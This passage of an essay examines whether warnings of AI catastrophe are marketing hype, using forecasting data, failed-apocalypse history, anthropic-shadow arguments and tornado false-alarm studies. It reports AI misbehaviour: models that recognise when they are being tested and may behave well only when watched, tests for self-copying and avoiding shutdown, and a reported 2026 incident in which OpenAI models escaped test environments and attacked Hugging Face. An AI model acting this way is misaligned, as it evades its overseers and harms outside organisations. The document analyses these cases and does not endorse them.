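Test results need more care because a company can choose which to publish. The genomics researcher Benjamin Haibe-Kains called Google's mammogram study "more an advertisement for cool technology" than reproducible science, because it gave too little detail for others to check. Scientific American, which quotes him, cites a review from about 2020 that found only 15% of AI studies shared their code. Tests by outside groups such as Epoch AI and METR avoid much of this problem. Sales figures are fairly hard to fake, but they show only that customers want the product,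 as with the expert systems of the 1980s.

### Warnings from people with nothing to sell

We can also test this explanation by asking whether people without the motive said the same things. In 1951, before AI had an industry or a name, Alan Turing said in a talk that thinking machines would soon outstrip us and that we should expect them to take control at some stage.

Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, warned in *Science* in 1960 that a machine might pursue the purpose we had given it when we really wanted something else, and act too fast for us to stop it. He had publicly refused to do military work since 1947, so a wish for defence funding is unlikely to explain his warning. The reassurance came from an employee of a computer company. Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written a famous draughts-playing program, replied in the same journal that machines could have no will of their own.

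I. J. Good is a less clear case. In 1965 he wrote that an ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell us how to control it. But he badly wanted somebody to build one, and his warning about control takes up only a few words.

These men may all have been wrong, but their warnings show that nobody invented the idea that AI is dangerous to sell AI products. A critic who thinks the idea is only advertising has to explain why it existed before the products did.

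University researchers are also useful witnesses, though many consult for companies or hold shares. Yoshua Bengio, a professor in Montreal, complained around 2020 that AI systems "still make stupid mistakes". In 2023 he signed the open letter calling for a pause in developing more powerful systems. He had built his reputation on deep learning, and continuing to celebrate it would have been more comfortable for him.

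### Coxon's resignation

Courts sometimes accept second-hand reports of what a person said if it was against that person's interest, on the theory that people seldom harm themselves with statements they don't believe. Coxon's warning partly meets this description. He left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested, according to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. But he still owns shares in OpenAI, where he worked before Anthropic, so he could profit if warnings of doom raise the value of AI companies in general.

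He also said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors, and that the company's fear of OpenAI and China sometimes seemed excessive. Someone who only wanted to make the danger sound imminent would probably have left out the first point. Including it makes him more believable about what he saw, such as models that recognise when people are testing them, which he called "just a daily fact" of the work.

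Giving up money shows that a person believes a forecast, but not that the forecast is true. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) thinks the extinction forecast is absurd, but he defends Coxon against people who lied about Coxon's career or called him a political operative without real evidence. Coxon spent about three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, and Marcus thinks this qualifies him to testify to what many people there believe, but not to say whether they are right.

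### Belief, status and community

A sceptic can go further and argue that money was never the main problem. Coxon's post had more than 115 million views within days. Jacobin describes the profession he came from as one where people have long swapped estimates of the probability of doom. People whose colleagues expect a catastrophe will find it easier to expect one too, and they may lose friends if they admit doubt. In 1844 some followers of the American preacher William Miller gave up a good deal for a false belief, leaving their crops in the fields because they expected the world to end that October.

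This is a good reply, so sincerity is weaker evidence than Coxon's admirers suppose. Community pressure is also harder to correct for than money, because no record shows who is under it in the way a share register shows who owns stock. One partial remedy is to give more weight to people who changed their minds before they joined the group, as Bengio seems to have done. Another is to count fifty close colleagues as nearer to one independent witness than to fifty.

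Doubters have interests and communities of their own. Messer co-founded Collective[i], which sells AI to businesses, so he presumably doesn't want his customers to be afraid of AI. Jones's article ends with an invitation to join a march. Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, accuses AI companies of using predictions of doom to impress investors. The news site Zeteo paired this essay with one by someone who thinks the threat is real, and the editor's note introducing them asked readers to buy a subscription, so Zeteo stood to gain from both. *Technological Hype and AI in Journalism* (2025) finds that news organisations can gain attention and standing by resisting hype as well as by adopting it.

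*Start Where the Pain Is*, from Critical Studies of Education & Technology, describes Vinsel's 2024 complaint that academic critics, too, prefer to study the latest hyped technology instead of older ones that are already hurting people. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) found that doubts that AI will cause human extinction often appear in the media but are hardly ever worked out rigorously in academic publications.

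Companies can profit from reassurance too, since a government that thinks AI is harmless has less reason to regulate it. Messer cites a March 2026 paper in which Anthropic's economists found no detectable rise in unemployment among the workers most exposed to AI. He trusts it because it contradicts the frightening claims he says the company promotes. But a company that expects to be blamed for lost jobs would also have a reason to publish that result. The finding may well be right, and Messer's better evidence for it is a Danish study of 25,000 employees that reached the same conclusion.

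### What has changed since the 1960s

| Period | Who paid | Who used the results | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960s | Mostly the military | Few people outside the laboratories | Papers, and demonstrations that researchers had prepared |
| 1980s | Companies, and governments worried about Japan | Firms with narrow technical tasks | Whether their own system saved them money |
| 2026 | Investors and paying customers | The general public | Any released model, and proofs that a computer can verify |

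A reader of *Life* in 1970 could not find out what the robot Shakey could actually do. Today, someone who doubts a company's claims can usually try the product in a few minutes, and outside groups test the main models within days of their release. This makes it much riskier for companies to exaggerate what a released model can do, though they still do it.

Outsiders have a harder time checking what happens inside the companies. Anthropic says in its prospectus that its models write "a large and growing share" of its code and do more and more of its research. This is limited evidence that AI is improving itself, though Jones says there is none. It comes from an interested party, but a company can be taken to court for misleading investors in a prospectus, a risk that professors making forecasts in the 1960s didn't face. That protection doesn't extend to dates for AGI or probabilities of extinction.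 They are as hard to check in advance as Simon's forecast was in 1960, and many of the people who give them have far more money at stake than he did.

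## Whether failed promises count against warnings of danger

I. J. Good's prediction of an ultraintelligent machine by 2000 failed. But his remark about keeping the machine under control concerned what would happen once it existed, which nobody has yet been able to test. Campanella (2024) writes in *Which AI Risks Matter* that overconfident predictions are "as old as the field itself". This is consistent with his view that there is good reason to take the risks seriously.

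Most warnings about AI combine two claims. One is that AGI will arrive within a certain period. The other is that if people build AGI before they know how to make it do what they want, the result may be catastrophic. Ignoring catastrophes that weaker AI might cause, the risk over a period is

chance of AGI in the period × chance of catastrophe if AGI arrives

Suppose a reader thinks AGI has a 60% chance of arriving within ten years and a 95% chance by 2100, and that if it arrives, there is a 20% chance of catastrophe. The reader then learns about Herbert Simon's and Marvin Minsky's failed predictions, and lowers the first two figures to 20% and 80%.

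| Period | Risk before | Risk after |
|---|---|---|
| Ten years | 60% × 20% = 12% | 20% × 20% = 4% |
| Until 2100 | 95% × 20% = 19% | 80% × 20% = 16% |

The failed timelines cut the ten-year risk by two thirds, but the risk until 2100 by only about a sixth. They are a reasonable objection to Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade, if that estimate depends on AGI arriving soon, but a poor objection to an estimate with no date. The blogger Scott Alexander has put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at between one in five and one in three, and Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, notes that he gave no date. Pinker mentions this alongside *AI 2027*, a scenario Alexander co-wrote, and remarks that 2027 is only weeks away. But in that scenario AI only becomes superhuman in 2027, and in the passage Pinker quotes, it kills nearly everyone in mid-2030.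 If neither happens on schedule, readers should trust Alexander's dates less, but they will have learned little about what AGI would do.

### A disagreement that isn't about when AGI arrives

For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues had 11 people who were worried about AI argue with 11 sceptics for eight weeks in the spring of 2023. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The researchers asked about "powerful AI", which would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. The median sceptic gave it a 90% chance of existing by 2100, and the median worried participant gave it 88%. But the sceptics put the chance of extinction or permanent collapse from AI by then at 0.12%, while the worried group put it at 20%.

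Dividing one median by another gives a rough estimate of the chance of catastrophe if powerful AI arrives: about 0.13% for the sceptics and 23% for the worried group. Nearly all of their disagreement is therefore about this chance. If the worried participants halved their 88% estimate that powerful AI will arrive this century because of AI's history of missed dates, their overall risk estimate would still be about 10%. To reach the sceptics' overall risk estimate by lowering the 88% alone, they would have to cut it to about 0.5%, which the sceptics themselves would have thought absurd.

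The two groups did disagree about how fast things would change afterwards. The worried group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. But over the next thousand years, the sceptics put the chance of a very bad outcome from AI at 30%, not far below the worried group's 40%. Such outcomes included extinction or a halving of the population. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly. AI's missed deadlines give that assumption some support, so they can affect the second factor indirectly.

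Good's forecast of explosive progress and his remark about control both depended on machines designing better machines. If he got the date wrong because he underestimated how hard AI research is, he may also have overestimated how fast a machine could improve itself. Slower improvement would give people more time to notice and fix problems. A later arrival might also help if people used the extra years to work on control.

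### A century of failed alarms

Critics can also attack the second factor by pointing to earlier predictions of catastrophe. Mueller quotes H. G. Wells, who wrote that the end of "everything we call life" was close at hand, and the American ambassador Joseph Grew, who thought a future war with the Soviet Union was as certain as anything in this world. The historian Arnold Toynbee thought that wars were becoming steadily more intense and that the Second World War had not been the climax. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, adds that *The New Republic* announced an age of famine in 1964, and that writers in the early 1970s thought the earth could not sustain four billion people, though it now has eight billion.

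Eminent, well-informed people often expect catastrophes that don't happen. Their fear is therefore weak evidence of danger, just as a forecast of AGI is weak evidence if the forecaster would make it whether or not AGI was coming. This is a fair reason to give less weight to a list of famous scientists who are worried about AI, but it doesn't show that they are wrong.

The failed alarms also differ in what their failure shows. The famine predictions had rough dates, the dates passed, and the population kept growing. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) also lists the claim that nuclear war would kill everyone as a failed prediction. But there has been no war in which both sides used nuclear weapons, so nobody knows whether one would kill everyone. Only the prediction that such a war was coming failed. A warning about AGI also combines a claim about the danger with a claim about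 when it will arrive, and it could be right about the danger and wrong about the date.

Mueller also approves of a *New York Times* editorial which argued that society "can restrain a dangerous innovation once it decides to". If such restraint explains why nuclear weapons have not destroyed civilisation, the people who feared them were right about the danger but wrong to think, as Hans Morgenthau did in 1979, that nothing could be done. Mueller's history is better evidence against fatalism about AI than against concern about it.

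### Coffee, tobacco and leaded petrol

A 2024 social media thread made a simpler version of the argument, that people should relax about AI because they once worried about coffee and it turned out to be safe. Alexander replied that people have also worried too little, as with tobacco, which killed huge numbers of smokers, and leaded petrol, which poisoned children. He compared the thread's reasoning to arguing that AI must be a fish because someone once wrongly thought a halibut wasn't one. The coffee example shows only that at least one fear was mistaken, which everybody already knew.

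Alexander admitted that his own side argues this way. The computer scientist Stuart Russell likes to point out that Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. This shows that a confident expert can be wrong, but people have also been right when they called things impossible. Alexander said that anyone who wanted to use either kind of example properly would have to show that one kind of mistake is more common than the other, and that hardly anyone has tried.

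Some of the mocked fears came true. Kings disliked coffee houses because they thought people would plot revolutions there, and people did. *The Doomers Were Right* (Algon, 2025) collects other cases, such as machines putting textile workers out of work and books making people worse at reciting long poems from memory. The LessWrong user titotal objected that anyone can pick examples like these, and countered with failed predictions of the Rapture and of mass death from the "millennium bug" in computers. Titotal said the sceptics' real claim is that people are biased towards expecting an apocalypse. Testing that claim would require data that wasn't selected to make a point.

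Titotal is right that we need data, but the millennium bug shows how hard that data would be to collect. Programmers spent years repairing computers before 2000, so someone counting false alarms would have to decide whether the warnings about the bug were wrong or whether they prevented the damage by prompting those repairs.

Algon's examples also support warnings of extinction less than they support other warnings. They show that critics of a new technology often foresee its effects correctly, and that later generations mind those effects less. The weavers lost their livelihoods, but their descendants got cheap clothes. Extinction couldn't follow this pattern because it would leave no later generations.

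Even if most past warnings proved false, some concern would still be reasonable. If only one in fifty serious warnings of mass death came true, a reader with no other information should give the next one a 2% chance. One of the sceptics in Rosenberg's study wrote that "a 1% risk is a high risk" for the end of humanity.

### Whether survivors can trust the record

If a prediction of human extinction came true, nobody would be left to record it. *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that "for all we know, doomsday preachers may be great at their job" and concludes that past failed predictions should not reassure us.

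The post borrows this idea from Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, who were mainly concerned with natural dangers such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. Their simplest example can be told with a thousand planets. Each has a 50% chance of a huge eruption, and people have a 10% chance of surviving one. About 500 planets have no eruption. On the other 500, people survive on only 50. Of the 550 planets that still have people, 50 had an eruption, or about 9%. Survivors who estimated the risk from how often eruptions appear in such histories would get 9%, when the true figure is 5.5 times higher. In general, if *P* is the chance of the disaster and *Q* the chance of surviving it, the share of inhabited planets with a disaster in their past is

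*PQ* / (1 − *P* + *PQ*)

This share falls to zero as *Q* does, however large *P* is. Ćirković and colleagues concluded that "we should have no confidence" in estimates, based on history, of the probability of an event that would certainly have killed everyone.

The arithmetic is correct, but several critics, including Crisford (2022) in *Against Anthropic Shadow*, think the conclusion doesn't follow. A comment below the forum post gives a simple version of the objection. Somebody tosses a biased coin hundreds of times, and each time it lands heads there is some chance that a blue tile is painted red. People whose tile is still blue will have seen fewer heads than average. But anyone who has counted the heads should still estimate the coin's bias from the count, because the tile's colour gives no further information about the bias.

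Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, shows that a long historical record is a reliable guide to risk. Histories with survivors contain fewer disasters than the real risk would suggest, but survival is also more likely when the risk is low, so our survival is evidence of low risk. Thomas shows that these two effects cancel. Suppose the chance of an extinction is either 1% or 50% a century. Life would survive ten centuries about 90% of the time in the first case and 0.1% in the second. Survivors would see no extinctions in either case, but they should strongly suspect that they live in the safer world.

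Defenders of the shadow answer that the coin-tosser could have seen a red tile, whereas dead people can't observe anything. Thomas replies that people should reason from the evidence they have, even if they couldn't have had different evidence. He imagines a Martian watching the Earth over the same centuries from a safe distance. The Martian would conclude from the lack of fatal eruptions that they are rare, and people on Earth, who know the same facts, have no good reason to disagree.

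If Thomas is right, the survivorship argument doesn't excuse people whose predictions failed. How much those failures count against them depends on how confident they were. For example, twenty warnings about twenty unrelated dangers might all fail to come true.

| Chance of catastrophe in each case | Chance that all twenty pass safely |
|---|---|
| 50% | About 1 in a million |
| 10% | 12% |
| 1% | 82% |

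If none of twenty predicted disasters happened, that would be overwhelming evidence against people who had given each one even odds, moderate evidence against people who had said 10%, and almost no evidence against people who had said 1%. Most of the alarmists Mueller quotes sounded close to certain, so their failures discredit near-certain predictions much more than an estimate like Hubinger's.

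On Thomas's argument, a long history of exposure to a danger is informative. Humanity has survived a great many years with volcanoes but none with AGI, so its survival provides almost no evidence about the second factor.

### Yudkowsky's earlier predictions

Eliezer Yudkowsky did as much as anyone to spread the idea that AGI could kill everyone, and by 2022 he thought this was almost certain to happen. Garfinkel reviewed Yudkowsky's older forecasts in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (June 2022). In 1999, when he was about twenty, Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology powerful enough to destroy the planet to arrive "no later than 2010". In 2001 he thought that around 2008 or 2010 his own small team would probably build an AI that surpassed humans. In a 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, he pictured a few programmers in a basement, with some deep insights and little computing power,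 writing an AI that could rewrite itself. Hanson thought computing power and data would matter more.

The 2001 forecast is another missed date for AGI. The nanotechnology forecast is more relevant to Yudkowsky's present view because it was a confident warning that a new technology would soon destroy humanity. Garfinkel concedes that it may be unfair to hold a person to something he wrote at twenty, and acknowledges that he chose unfavorable examples and that a full review would make Yudkowsky's record look better. He also notes that Hanson praised Cyc, the project to write down common sense by hand, which now looks like a dead end. He concludes only that people should read Yudkowsky's arguments but give his probability of doom no more weight than that of any other intelligent person who has thought about the subject for a long time. Garfinkel's own estimate for this century was in the low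 to middle single digits.

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, replied that Yudkowsky had seen the subject's importance long before most people, and that in a new field "a mixed track record is the price of entry". Cautious people have cleaner records largely because they have made fewer big claims. Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident, but proposed correcting for that while still giving his general outlook a lot of weight. Garfinkel answered that being an unusually original thinker is different from giving reliable probabilities.

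Both points are reasonable, and which matters more depends on the decision. Someone choosing what to read about AI risk mainly needs good ideas, while someone dividing money between AI and other dangers needs good estimates of how likely each one is. One commenter pointed out that if AI has a 99.99% chance of killing everyone, preventing a deadly pandemic saves humanity's future in only one case in ten thousand, compared with half of cases if the chance is 50%. Garfinkel later said of his post that he should have either dropped his overall claim about deference or defended it more explicitly.

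Events since 2022 have given mixed support to Yudkowsky's 2008 picture. AI companies spend enormous sums on computing power, which makes the basement scenario even less plausible than it was. But their models now do a growing part of AI research, so it is more plausible that AI could speed up its own improvement. Yudkowsky's record is still a good reason not to adopt his near-certainty, but it has little bearing on estimates by people who reached their own conclusions. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, forecasters' accuracy about the near future was no guide to whose estimates of extinction risk to trust.

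### Evidence from tests

People can study how AI systems behave without trusting anyone's forecasts. For example, a testing organisation might give a model a hacking exercise, with internet access and no safeguards, and find that it attacks a real software project unrelated to the exercise. The model might also describe such an attack as harmful when asked separately.

That result would support part of the conditional claim, namely that a capable system may do harm its makers don't want even when it can recognise the harm. An exercise run without safeguards would be a poor guide to how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use, but a better guide to what it might do if safeguards failed.

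For this to lead to a global catastrophe, far more capable systems would have to behave in the same way, their developers would have to miss the problem or fail to fix it, and the systems would have to overcome everyone who tried to stop them. The imagined exercise would provide some evidence about the first of these, but it could be hard to interpret. If later models attacked less often, their developers might have reduced the problem, or the models might only have learned to behave well when they think somebody is watching. Jacob Coxon reported seeing models recognise when people were testing them, so the second explanation is a real possibility. The exercise would provide no evidence about whether an AI could defeat a determined effort by governments and companies to shut it down.

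The sceptics in Rosenberg's study said demonstrations would move them more than theoretical arguments. One of the best questions the two groups found was whether METR or a similar organisation would discover by 2030 that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The researchers expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups. They illustrated the effect of a fairly informative result with a hypothetical sceptic who puts the risk of catastrophe by 2100 at 1%, and who would raise that to about 3.4% if some worrying event occurred and lower it to about 0.4% if it didn't. An attack on one software project would be less alarming than an AI that can copy itself and avoid shutdown, so it should probably change such a sceptic's estimate by less.

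## False alarms and the boy who cried wolf

Jones called his attack on AI companies *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*. In Aesop's fable, a shepherd boy shouts that a wolf is attacking the flock, and the villagers run to help and find no wolf. He does this two or three times. When a wolf really comes, nobody answers his shouts, and the wolf kills the sheep.

In the story of the boy who cried wolf, the villagers were right to trust the boy less after each false alarm. If he would shout whether or not there was a wolf, his shouts were no evidence either way. The same is true of forecasts from someone who always predicts AGI within twenty years. But the boy's false alarms didn't make a wolf any less likely to come. The villagers' mistake was to leave the flock with a guard they no longer believed, when they could have sent someone else.

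Jones thinks exaggerated warnings have made the public suspicious, but he also calls the threat from AI "very real" and gives bioweapons and attacks on infrastructure as examples.

### Why a good lookout is usually wrong

Suppose the villagers replace the boy with an honest lookout. A wolf comes on 100 of the next 10,000 nights. She raises the alarm on 90% of the nights with a wolf and on 5% of the nights without one.

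| | Wolf | No wolf | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 90 hits | 495 false alarms | 585 |
| No alarm | 10 misses | 9,405 quiet nights | 9,415 |

Suppose a wolf comes on 1% of nights, and a lookout makes a mistake on one night in twenty. About 85% of her alarms are false, because wolf-free nights are so common that even a small error rate on them produces more false alarms than true ones. Her alarms are still useful. An alarm raises the chance of a wolf from 1% to about 15%, and silence lowers it to about 0.1%.

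Tornado forecasters have much the same problem. Lim, Liu and Egnoto report in *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019) that American forecasters warn of about seven in ten tornadoes, and that about three in four of their warnings are false alarms.

Someone who shouted on 585 nights picked at random would be wrong about 99% of the time, so the villagers could tell the lookout from the boy, but only after some wolves had come. No AI system has yet caused a global catastrophe, so nobody can tell this way which of the people warning of one are good lookouts.

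### When an unlikely danger is worth acting on

A precaution is worth taking if the probability of harm times the loss is greater than the cost of the precaution. With *p* for the probability, *L* for the loss and *C* for the cost, the rule is to act when

*p* > *C* / *L*

*The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) compares the cost of answering the boy's alarm with the value of the sheep at risk. If six villagers each give up an hour's work worth $10, responding costs $60, while three sheep at $200 each are worth $600. The boy should therefore shout whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10%, and as many as 90% of his honest alarms could be false. Roulston and Smith suggest that his only mistake may have been to overestimate how rational the villagers were.

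If a loss would be 100 times the cost of preventing it, the precaution is worthwhile whenever the probability of the loss is above 1%. Suppose a precaution costs $1,000, the possible loss is $100,000 and the chance of it is 2% each time. A hundred precautions cost $100,000 and prevent, on average, two losses totaling $200,000. The other 98 precautions turn out to be unnecessary, but the policy saves twice what it costs. At a probability just over 1%, about 99 alarms in 100 would be false, and the policy would still save more than it costs.

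A forum post called *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf* retells the story with a boy who warns of a 5% chance of a wolf. No wolf comes the first two times, the villagers decide he is an alarmist, and on the third day a wolf eats them. They judged him too soon, because even if 5% is the right estimate, two warnings in a row will pass without a wolf about 90% of the time. A hundred in a row would pass without a wolf only about 0.6% of the time, so that record would suggest that the boy's 5% was too high.

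The usual objection to the rule is that precautions cost more than its users admit. The simple version assumes that the precaution always works. If it prevents only half the loss, the disaster must be twice as likely to justify it. Many costs also recur. If the risk of an AI catastrophe is 1% over a century, it is roughly 0.01% a year, so an ongoing restriction on AI research is worthwhile only if it costs less than a ten-thousandth of the loss each year. A year without new AI systems could also delay medicines they might have helped find.

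Another objection is that a large enough imagined loss can justify anything. If human extinction would be a billion times worse than banning computers, a chance of slightly more than one in a billion that computers will cause it is enough to justify the ban. Philosophers call an extreme case of this "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger gets your wallet by promising an astronomically large reward that you can't quite rule out. The same reasoning supports the opposite policy, because there may be a one-in-a-billion chance that only computers could save humanity from some future plague. The reasoning is useless when the probabilities are guesses like these. The objection doesn't apply to Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10%. Critics have to argue that the estimate is wrong, because a real 10% chance of losing far less than everything would justify a great deal of precaution.

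### Whether people stop listening

If false alarms make people ignore warnings, a forecaster may do better to warn less often than the rule recommends. Roulston and Smith work out a simple case. Suppose forecast probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, precautions cost almost nothing, and the forecaster warns whenever the probability is above some threshold *t*. A low threshold means more false alarms, so suppose also that the share of people who obey is equal to *t*. The share of disasters that get a warning is 1 − *t*², so the share of losses that people avoid is

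*t* × (1 − *t*²)

This is greatest when *t* is 1/√3, or about 58%. If false alarms did not affect obedience, the best threshold would be close to zero. Britain's Met Office used 60% for its early warnings of severe weather, but the match may be a coincidence, since Roulston and Smith chose their formula for obedience because it was simple. They say that researchers don't understand well how people really respond.

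Some of the best evidence on the effects of false alarms comes from tornado warnings. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different proportions of false alarms, adjusting for other influences on casualties. It estimated that a tornado would kill 12% to 29% more people and injure 14% to 32% more where the proportion was one standard deviation higher. The false alarms weren't randomly assigned, so some other difference between the areas could explain part of this. But the National Weather Service reached a similar conclusion about Joplin, Missouri, where a tornado killed 158 people in 2011. The agency found that frequent sirens had left many residents complacent, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*.

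*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) did assign false alarms at random. Its 354 students played managers deciding on each of 60 nights whether to salt a town's roads, which froze on 18 of those nights. Salting cost $1,000, and failing to salt before a freeze cost $5,000, so it paid to salt when the chance of freezing was above 20%. A computer advised most of the students, using different thresholds for different groups. The table uses the fuller results in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014).

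| Computer advised salting at | False alarms | Freezes missed | Students' trust (1 to 6) | Expected cost of students' decisions, per night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% or more | 38 of 56 | 0 | 2.33 | $1,056 |
| 20% or more | 29 of 45 | 2 | 2.63 | $1,019 |
| 30% or more | 18 of 30 | 6 | 2.74 | $1,012 |
| 40% or more | 8 of 15 | 11 | 2.76 | $1,020 |

Students who got the most false alarms trusted the advice least and made the most expensive decisions. They had some reason for distrust, because salting at a 10% chance of freezing wastes money. More worryingly, students trusted a computer that missed 11 of the 18 freezes at least as much as one that missed two, so a forecaster could apparently keep people's trust while rarely warning them.

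Raising the threshold from 20% to 30% made no significant difference to decisions or obedience. Telling students the chance of freezing helped much more. With the threshold at 20%, this cut the expected cost from $1,050 a night to $991, and the students followed the advice more often. But the share of false alarms ranged only from 53% to 68%, so the experiment can't show how people treat warnings that almost never come true.

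Lim and colleagues found little effect from false alarms. In 2016 they surveyed about 4,000 adults in twelve southeastern states and compared the answers with five years of local tornado warnings. On average, about 87% of the warnings in a respondent's county had been false alarms, but people guessed about 39%, and their guesses were unrelated to the actual rate. The actual rate also didn't predict whether they said they had taken precautions during a past tornado. About 58% said a false alarm would make them more likely to listen next time. These answers depend on memory and good intentions, so they are weaker evidence than data on deaths. An earlier survey of 804 Americans, which Lim and colleagues cite, found that people took fewer precautions where false alarms were more common.

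False alarms therefore probably do some damage, though people tolerate a surprising number of them. *False Alarm and Near Miss Considerations* (Mackie, 2023) reports that people usually respond just as well to the next warning if they understand why the last one was false. But people who already doubt that AI could cause a catastrophe may lose patience much sooner than people in Alabama, who know that tornadoes exist.

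### Disasters that people prevented

A warning can look like a false alarm because people acted on it. If the villagers drive off a wolf before anyone sees it, they may decide the boy was lying.

The year 2000 computer problem is the standard example. Many programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they could mistake 2000 for 1900. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and very little went wrong. Sceptics point out that Italy and South Korea did much less to prepare and also had few problems. Defenders reply that those countries relied less on old custom software and benefited from corrected products that American companies sold worldwide.

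The fault was real. In Sheffield, an uncorrected hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave more than 150 of them wrong estimates of the chance that their baby had Down's syndrome. It is much less clear that unrepaired computers would have caused the widespread blackouts and bank failures that some people predicted. The repairs probably prevented many expensive nuisances, though some of the money spent on them was probably wasted.

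When a predicted disaster doesn't happen, whoever warned of it can say that the warning prevented it. The best way to test that claim is to look at what happened where nobody took the precaution, as in Sheffield or Italy.

### The model that was "too dangerous to release"

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights that could write a page or more of coherent text. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) said the company would withhold the full model because of "concerns about malicious applications of the technology". It published a version about 8% of the size instead. The company feared people would use GPT-2 to produce misleading news, impersonate others online, and automate spam and abusive posts. The announcement did not mention human extinction or give any probabilities. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and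 added that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today".

Headlines left out much of this caution. The Next Web describes many reports that day of an AI too dangerous to release, and suggests that "OpenAI improves machine learning model for text generator" would have been more accurate. Experts disagreed about the decision. EFF, a digital rights group, criticised OpenAI for hinting at dangers without backing them up. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the company, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to make.

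OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in May and August. By then it knew of five other groups that had built their own copies of the full model, according to *How to Share Dangerous AI*. In November it released the full model and reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", though its partners had shown that extremists could train the model to write propaganda. OpenAI also expected the danger to grow as models became more reliable.

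The delay probably did not prevent a disaster, since no wave of misuse is known to have followed GPT-2's full release. The warning was largely a false alarm about that model, but it was more accurate about language models in general, because people have since used more capable ones for phishing and propaganda. Withholding the model for nine months also had few downsides, at least until critics began citing it against later warnings.

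In July 2026, after OpenAI reported that its models had carried out a cyberattack, Thickstun's *Be skeptical of OpenAI's rogue hacker agent story* recalled GPT-2 and argued that when OpenAI proclaims how dangerous AI is, investors hear how powerful it is. Two months later, *The New York Times* reported that two employees had warned executives that the company was not monitoring its new models properly during tests. The executives had gone ahead to meet their release dates, and the models had later broken out of their test environments and attacked the AI company Hugging Face and other organisations. In *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, Marcus (2026), a critic of AI hype, called this the nightmare he had been warning about for three years. He denies that the models went "rogue", because he thinks they did what their makers programmed them to do. But he blames the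 company for ignoring a warning, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the danger was only advertising.

### Which AI warnings events have tested

| Warning | When events could test it | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People could misuse GPT-2 for fake news and spam | From November 2019 | Little sign of it with that model |
| OpenAI was not monitoring its models properly in tests | During the tests | Models broke out and attacked other organisations |
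| *AI 2027*'s scenario of superhuman AI in 2027 and near-extinction in 2030 | End of 2027; mid-2030 | Neither date has passed |
| Jacob Coxon: AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade" | About 2030 | Not yet tested |
| Hubinger: more than a 10% chance of extinction within a decade | 2036 | Not yet tested |

Jones lists alarms about lost jobs, imminent catastrophe and loss of control, and writes that "None of that has come to pass." He published this a month after the report about Hugging Face. That temporary escape was far from a permanent loss of human control, but the models did get out of their developer's control. His list also includes Bill Gates's promise to end spam and Elon Musk's forecast of people on Mars, which were not warnings.

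The extinction warnings are hard to test even when they have dates. Coxon's "could" is compatible with any outcome. Hubinger gave a number, but survival until 2036 would be only 1.1 times as likely if the risk were 1% as it would be if the risk were 10% (99% against 90%).

People who give such warnings could make them easier to check by naming events they expect to happen first. Suppose a researcher says there is an 80% chance that by the end of 2028 some model will copy itself to outside computers and keep running for a week despite its developer's efforts to stop it, and a sceptic says 10%. The result would favour the researcher by eight to one if this happens, and the sceptic by 4.5 to one if it doesn't. Either result would give the public much stronger evidence than another decade of survival, though the two could still disagree about whether such a model would go on to kill anyone.

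It would also help to separate a standing risk from an immediate danger. American forecasters issue a tornado "watch" when the weather could produce a tornado and a "warning" when they have seen one or detected signs of one on radar. Hubinger, who thinks present models are low-risk, has in effect issued a watch. A commenter on the parable similarly distinguishes saying every day that a wolf might come from shouting that one is in the village. Another points out that counter-terrorism officials agree in advance on alert levels and the response to each. An AI company could publish in advance which test results would make it stop training a model and which would make it withdraw its warning.
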